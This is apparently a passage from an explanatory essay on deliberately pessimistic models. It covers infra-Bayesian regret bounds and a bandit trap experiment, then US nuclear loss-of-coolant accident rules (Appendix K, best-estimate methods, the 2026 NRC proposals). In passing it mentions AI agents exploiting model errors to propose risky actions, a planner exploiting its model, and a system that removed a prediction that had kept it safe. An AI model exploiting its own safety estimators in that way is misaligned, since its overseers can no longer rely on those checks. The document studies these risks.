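Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that chooses an action a in each of T rounds and earns a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M gives a set of distributions M(a) for each action. It counts as true if the actual distribution always lies in the set, even if that distribution changes from round to round in response to the agent. Several hypotheses can be true at once. The agent's regret with respect to a true hypothesis M is

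T · (max over a of min over μ in M(a) of the expected reward) − (expected total reward)

in the worst environment consistent with M. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to the highest level that any true hypothesis guarantees, or exceeds it.

Their algorithm makes forecasts with a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, whose wealth serves as the hypothesis's weight. If the market's forecast lies inside the hypothesis's set, the bettor's wealth does not change, whatever the agent observes. Requests from phones therefore can't reduce the weight of a hypothesis that leaves the share of phones open.

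A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

For tasks with T episodes of H steps each, S states and A actions, they prove that regret grows no faster than about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For another class of problems, they improve the bound in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) from quadratic to linear in the number of dimensions.

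These results weaken the need for a true hypothesis but do not remove it. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true but does not guarantee any reward, so the agent benefits only if it has a hypothesis that is both true and informative.

The bounds also do not protect against irreversible harm. A bad round adds at most 1 to the regret, and the next round starts afresh. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so even without the other factors the bound would allow 100 disastrous rounds. The server agent must not delete the database even once. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because some mistakes cannot be undone. They cite a 2019 result by Kosoy that bounds regret for an agent with an expert mentor, but it requires a finite list of models that contains the true one.

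### A first test with a trap

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). It handles only problems without states, where an action does not affect later rounds.

In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with 30%, but the agent did not know which was which. In a risky world, the better arm sometimes also carried a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worse case instead of assigning a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with ordinary Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

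| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is the expected loss compared with the best policy for the actual world. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls. The regret figures suggest that each run had 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore learned which arm was better and then avoided it, because that arm would be the trap in a risky world. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

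The Bayesian agent with the right expectations did just as well in the risky worlds. Every agent's hypotheses included both kinds of world, so the test shows that pessimism protects against badly chosen initial weights, but not that it protects an agent whose hypotheses leave out the true world.

### The cost of computation and caution

All these methods are hard to compute. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is practical only with very simple hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for episodic tasks is not efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows as √T. Aryal and colleagues' agent stores only the extreme points of each set, which works for small problems.

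Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and find a cautious hypothesis. They warn, however, that finding their guardrail's set of hypotheses is much harder than estimating the weights alone. The networks would also make errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk they underestimate. CAP's planner may have exploited its model's errors in the same way.

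The other main objection is that these agents may be too cautious. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Bengio and colleagues note that a simple hypothesis may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour.

Cohen and Hutter's agent already has such a mentor, but their results describe only the long run. The results don't limit how often the agent defers before then, so a human might have to supervise it for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99% pessimistic agent to outperform people on many tasks, because people often overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. That may be true, but the safety guarantee can require a β much closer to 1, as in the example with 20 bits, and an agent that pessimistic would exploit far fewer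 patterns.

The mentor can teach the agent that a new event is harmless by causing it. Since μ_E predicts zero reward after the event and actual rewards are always positive, the first reward after it reduces the weight of μ_E to zero. One demonstration therefore makes the agent less cautious, which is dangerous if the harm takes time to appear. If the mentor does something that causes a slow gas leak, the next reward will look normal, and the theorem will no longer guarantee that the agent avoids doing the same.

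## Deliberately pessimistic reactor accident models

Nuclear regulators have accepted false but pessimistic models for half a century. Before a company can run a power reactor in the United States, it must calculate what would happen if a large pipe broke. Since 1974, the rules have allowed it to use a model with known errors, on the assumption that these errors make the accident look worse than it would be. Engineers base these models on physics and experiments, and the models do not learn while the reactor runs. But as with learned models, the prediction may be wrong as long as the true outcome is no worse than predicted.

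### A broken pipe and a temperature limit

In most power reactors, water flows past thousands of thin metal tubes, called *cladding*, that hold pellets of uranium oxide. In a *loss-of-coolant accident*, a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. In the first stage, *blowdown*, the pressure falls and much of the water turns to steam and leaves through the break. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off *decay heat*. An emergency cooling system then pumps in water, which refills the bottom of the reactor vessel and rises through the core in the last stage, *reflood*.

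The main US rule, 10 CFR 50.46 (*Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems*), limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2200 °F (1204 °C). Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, because oxidised cladding is brittle. The reaction of the cladding with water or steam must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the decay heat requires.

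According to *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026), regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for a coolable shape.

### Errors that the rules prescribe

The older of the two permitted methods follows *Appendix K to Part 50* in the eCFR. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says Appendix K describes about 40 required and acceptable features of a model. The table lists some of the pessimistic ones.

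| Part of the calculation | What engineers must assume |
|---|---|
| Power before the break | 1.02 times the licensed power, to allow for instrument error |
| Decay heat | 1.2 times the values in a proposed standard from 1971, for a reactor that has been running forever |
| Reaction of cladding with steam | An equation from 1962, with an unlimited supply of steam |
| Boiling during blowdown | Once steam has blanketed a spot on the cladding, water does not wet it again |
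| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has occurred |
| Reflood slower than 1 inch (2.5 cm) per second | Only steam cools the fuel |

Engineers must ignore renewed wetting during blowdown even if their own calculation indicates that it would happen.

Some of the margins have shrunk. Since the NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), Appendix K has allowed companies to assume a lower power than before if they show that the lower value still covers the instrument error. For decay heat, the NRC concluded in *Item C-5* that a newer standard from 1979 was technically acceptable, but only for relaxing pessimism that Appendix K does not require. As of August 2026, Appendix K still prescribes the 1971 values multiplied by 1.2.

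### Why the calculated temperature should be too high

Let T(q, h) be the peak cladding temperature, where q is the true decay heat and h measures how well water and steam actually carry heat away. The model uses more heat, q⁺, and poorer cooling, h⁻. The argument changes one input at a time:

T(q, h) ≤ T(q⁺, h) ≤ T(q⁺, h⁻) ≤ 2200 °F

The first inequality holds if more heat raises the temperature. The second holds if poorer cooling raises it further when the extra heat is already present. The third is the result of the calculation.

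As a rough example, suppose the cladding settles at the temperature where cooling balances heating, so that it is hotter than the steam by an amount proportional to q/h. If the steam is at 150 °C and the true difference is 600 °C, the cladding reaches 750 °C. A model with 20% more heat and 20% poorer cooling predicts a difference of 600 × 1.2/0.8 = 900 °C, and so a cladding temperature of 1050 °C. This prediction is 300 °C too high but still within the limit.

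The model predicts a single course of events, which will almost certainly differ from the true one. The safety argument needs only a bound on the final result, not a set of predictions that contains the true course of events. This is enough because the emergency cooling system has a fixed design and, unlike a safety filter, does not use the model to choose its next action.

### Errors that cancel each other

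An error in the dangerous direction does no harm if other errors outweigh it. Suppose the model in the example uses 20% too much heat but also overestimates the cooling by 10%. The predicted excess is 600 × 1.2/1.1 = 655 °C, so the predicted temperature is 805 °C, which is 55 °C too high. If the engineers then correct only the heat, the predicted excess falls to 600/1.1 = 545 °C and the temperature to 695 °C, which is 55 °C too low, so removing one error has made the model unsafe.

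Appendix K addresses a real case of this kind, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, a 1963 formula for how heat passes from the cladding through a film of steam. Under some conditions it overestimates the cooling. Models approved after 17 October 1988 may not use it under those conditions. Older models may keep it until changes to the model lower the calculated peak temperature by a total of 50 °F (28 °C) or more. Regulators thus tolerate an error in the dangerous direction as long as the rest of the model retains most of its pessimism. SEE had no such safeguard when it deleted the false prediction that had kept its system from crashing.

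For this purpose, engineers add up the changes with their signs, so increases and decreases can cancel. To determine what companies must report to the NRC within 30 days, engineers instead add up the absolute sizes of all changes and errors, so that errors can't cancel. The total is significant if it exceeds 50 °F. For example, errors of +30 °F and −30 °F leave the calculated temperature unchanged but count as 60 °F.

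### When more heat leads to a cooler core

The bound assumes that the reactor temperature either only rises or only falls as each input increases. Stopping distance behaves this way, because weaker brakes always lengthen it, but reactor temperature sometimes rises over part of an input's range and falls over another.

One reason is that boiling water swells. Suppose, for illustration, that a small pipe breaks and water boils in a core 3.6 m high. Without bubbles, the water would initially be 2.7 m deep. With the true decay heat, bubbles make up 30% of the mixture, so it reaches 2.7/0.7 = 3.9 m and covers the core. The bubble-free depth falls by 0.5 cm per second as the water boils away. With 20% more heat, it falls by 0.6 cm per second, but the extra steam also raises the share of bubbles to 34%.

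| Time after the start | Height of the mixture, true heat | Height of the mixture, 20% more heat |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | 3.50 m | 3.64 m |
| 120 seconds | 3.00 m | 3.00 m |
| 180 seconds | 2.57 m | 2.45 m |

The top of the core emerges after 36 seconds with the true heat and after 54 seconds with the extra heat. If emergency water arrives after 50 seconds, the top 10 cm of the real core is already above the mixture and has begun to heat up, but the supposedly pessimistic calculation shows the core covered throughout. If the water arrives after three minutes, the extra heat is pessimistic, because by then it has boiled away more water and exposed more of the core.

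The calculation with extra heat also gets the timing wrong. Operators who relied on it would think they had 18 seconds more than they do before the core is uncovered. If emergency water arrived after 50 seconds, the calculation would show no exposed cladding, so engineers would have no reason to study what happens to it. Conservative assumptions in general are open to this objection, because they can predict the wrong sequence of events or leave out an important physical process, and the analysis may then miss what matters for safety.

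Whether a high or low estimate is pessimistic can also depend on the question. Engineers who check whether the building around the reactor will hold need a high estimate of the pressure inside it. For reflood, a low pressure is worse because steam is then less dense and holds back the rising water more. Appendix K therefore requires a conservative estimate of this pressure that assumes every installed system for reducing it works, although pessimism about most emergency equipment means assuming a failure.

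### Searching for the worst input

When engineers do not know in advance which assumption is worst, Appendix K often requires them to search for it. For example, they multiply the area of the break by a "discharge coefficient" to vary how fast water escapes. They must try at least three values between 0.6 and 1.0. If the results suggest that an even lower value would give a hotter core, they must keep lowering the coefficient until they find the maximum temperature. During reflood, they must assume that the main pumps are either locked or spinning freely, whichever gives the higher temperature. They must also study a range of break sizes and power distributions.

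Break size affects the speed of the accident. In *System Level Phenomena Observed in the Westinghouse Full Spectrum LOCA Methodology*, Shockling, Frepoli and Ohkawa (2011) used a realistic model to simulate small, intermediate and large breaks in one reactor design. They found that break size also influenced which physical processes were important, and that larger breaks led to higher peak temperatures.

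A search can still miss the worst case. If discharge coefficients of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 give temperatures of 1900, 2050 and 1950 °F, the maximum could lie at 0.7 or 0.9 and be above 2050 °F. Combinations of inputs are harder to search. Testing every combination of just the highest and lowest values of ten inputs takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, and the worst values may lie in between. Appendix K also fixes the decay heat factor at 1.2, so it does not require a search over decay heat, but in the small-break example engineers would need to try the lower decay heat value too.

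### Realistic models with a stated uncertainty

Originally, Appendix K was the only permitted method. On 16 September 1988, the NRC amended the rules to also allow a *best-estimate* model, which describes the accident as realistically as possible. Companies that use one must compare it with experiments, estimate the uncertainty of its results and allow for that uncertainty. The rule requires "a high level of probability" that the results would stay within the limits, but does not give a number.

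Suppose the engineers choose 95%. They can obtain a bound by giving every uncertain input a probability distribution and running the model 59 times, each time with a new random value for every input. Let T₉₅ be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would not exceed. The probability that all 59 runs stay below T₉₅ is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the hottest run is at least as hot as T₉₅ with just over 95% confidence.

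This argument holds even if the temperature rises over part of an input's range and falls over another part, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of inputs. In the small-break example, some of the random runs would use a decay heat close to the true value and show the exposed core.

The bound depends on the model and the distributions. If engineers set the distributions too narrow, T₉₅ will be too low, just as SafeOpt's bands were too narrow when β was too small. If every run uses the same formula and the formula overestimates the cooling, all 59 temperatures may be too low, and comparing them will not reveal the error. The bound also allows 5% of runs to be hotter than T₉₅, whereas the pessimistic model's chain of inequalities, where it holds, allows no exceptions.

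Engineers can combine the two methods, for example by running a realistic computer model with pessimistic input data. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guide *SSG-2 (Rev. 1) Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* covers a combined approach, as well as a conservative approach and best-estimate approaches with and without a quantified uncertainty. Using a realistic model with pessimistic inputs avoids false physics, but the calculated temperature can still be too low if it does not consistently rise or consistently fall as each input increases.

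### What too much pessimism can cost

Advocates of prescribed pessimism argue that it is easy to check, that it does not require a probability distribution for every input, and that a large margin may also cover errors nobody has thought of. Advocates of realistic models argue that these show the likely course of an accident and how far the plant really is from the limits. They also point to the growing number of experiments against which engineers can test such models.

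The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* warns that over-conservatism, like under-conservatism, can be an "enemy of safety". Combining several conservative inputs can easily give a ridiculously unrealistic result. If a result is proportional to five inputs, for example, raising each by 20% makes the result about 2.5 times as high. The institute considers it enough for the analysis as a whole to be conservative, even if some of its elements are not. The same principle applies in the example with cancelling errors, and it carries the same risk when someone later corrects one element.

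The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of rules proposed in July 2026, gives an example of pessimism that may do harm. Designers must show by calculation that control room operators would receive no more than 5 rem of radiation during an accident. According to the NRC, meeting this limit can lead to extra maintenance, which exposes workers to real radiation during normal operation. The NRC wants to raise the limit to 10 rem, or up to 25 rem for plants whose risk justifies it.

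The cooling rules may involve a similar trade-off. Plants must be ready for a complete break of the largest pipe, which is much less likely than a smaller break. The NRC argues that if the requirements for the largest breaks were less strict, some companies could adapt their equipment to deal better with smaller ones. But it acknowledges that companies could also run their reactors at higher power, which could increase the overall risk.

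### The rules in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the published rules still allowed both methods and set the limit at 2200 °F. The NRC has refused several requests to change them. In *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, it denied two petitions that used experiments on bundles of fuel rods to challenge parts of the rules. Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC in 2022 to remove the temperature and oxidation limits. The NRC denied his petition in July 2025, as PRIA's *NRC Says No to Nuclear Cooling Rule Changes, Keeps Status Quo* (2025) reports.

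The limits themselves may not be pessimistic enough. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the NRC proposed new criteria because research had found further ways in which cladding becomes brittle during an accident. If cladding fails below the temperature limit, an unsafe design can meet that limit even when the model overestimates the temperature.

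The proposal of July 2026 includes new criteria for brittle cladding and a voluntary alternative to the present cooling rules. It divides breaks by size at a "transition break size". For pressurised water reactors, this is the size of the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loop. These pipes are typically 12 to 14 inches in diameter, compared with about 30 inches for the main loop. The existing requirements would still apply up to the transition size. For larger breaks, companies could use best-estimate models, assume that no other equipment fails independently, and count on equipment that does not meet the strictest safety standards.

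The NRC based the transition size on expert estimates of how often pipes break. It started from the break size that experts expected once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, then increased it to allow for uncertainty and for causes the experts had not considered. It recently checked these estimates with new calculations of how cracks grow in pipes, and concluded that the estimates were still valid for the older reactor designs.

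For the larger breaks, the proposal describes best-estimate modelling as based on normal operating conditions "without biases or uncertainties". Such a calculation would include neither the deliberate pessimism of Appendix K nor the uncertainty allowance of the 1988 method. If its errors are equally likely in either direction, a plant with a calculated temperature exactly at the limit would have a 50% chance of exceeding it in a real accident. The NRC would rely mainly on the rarity of such breaks, although companies would still have to show that they could cope with one.

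In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, reviewed other parts of the package. Under the draft guidance, engineers would keep using conservative methods for events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years. For rarer events, they would use realistic methods but would also have to evaluate the key uncertainties and look for "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. The committee supports reducing excessive conservatism, but warns that removing prescriptive requirements could create new safety vulnerabilities. It also asked the NRC's staff to check the many changes for contradictions before they become final.

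The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, he expects the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.
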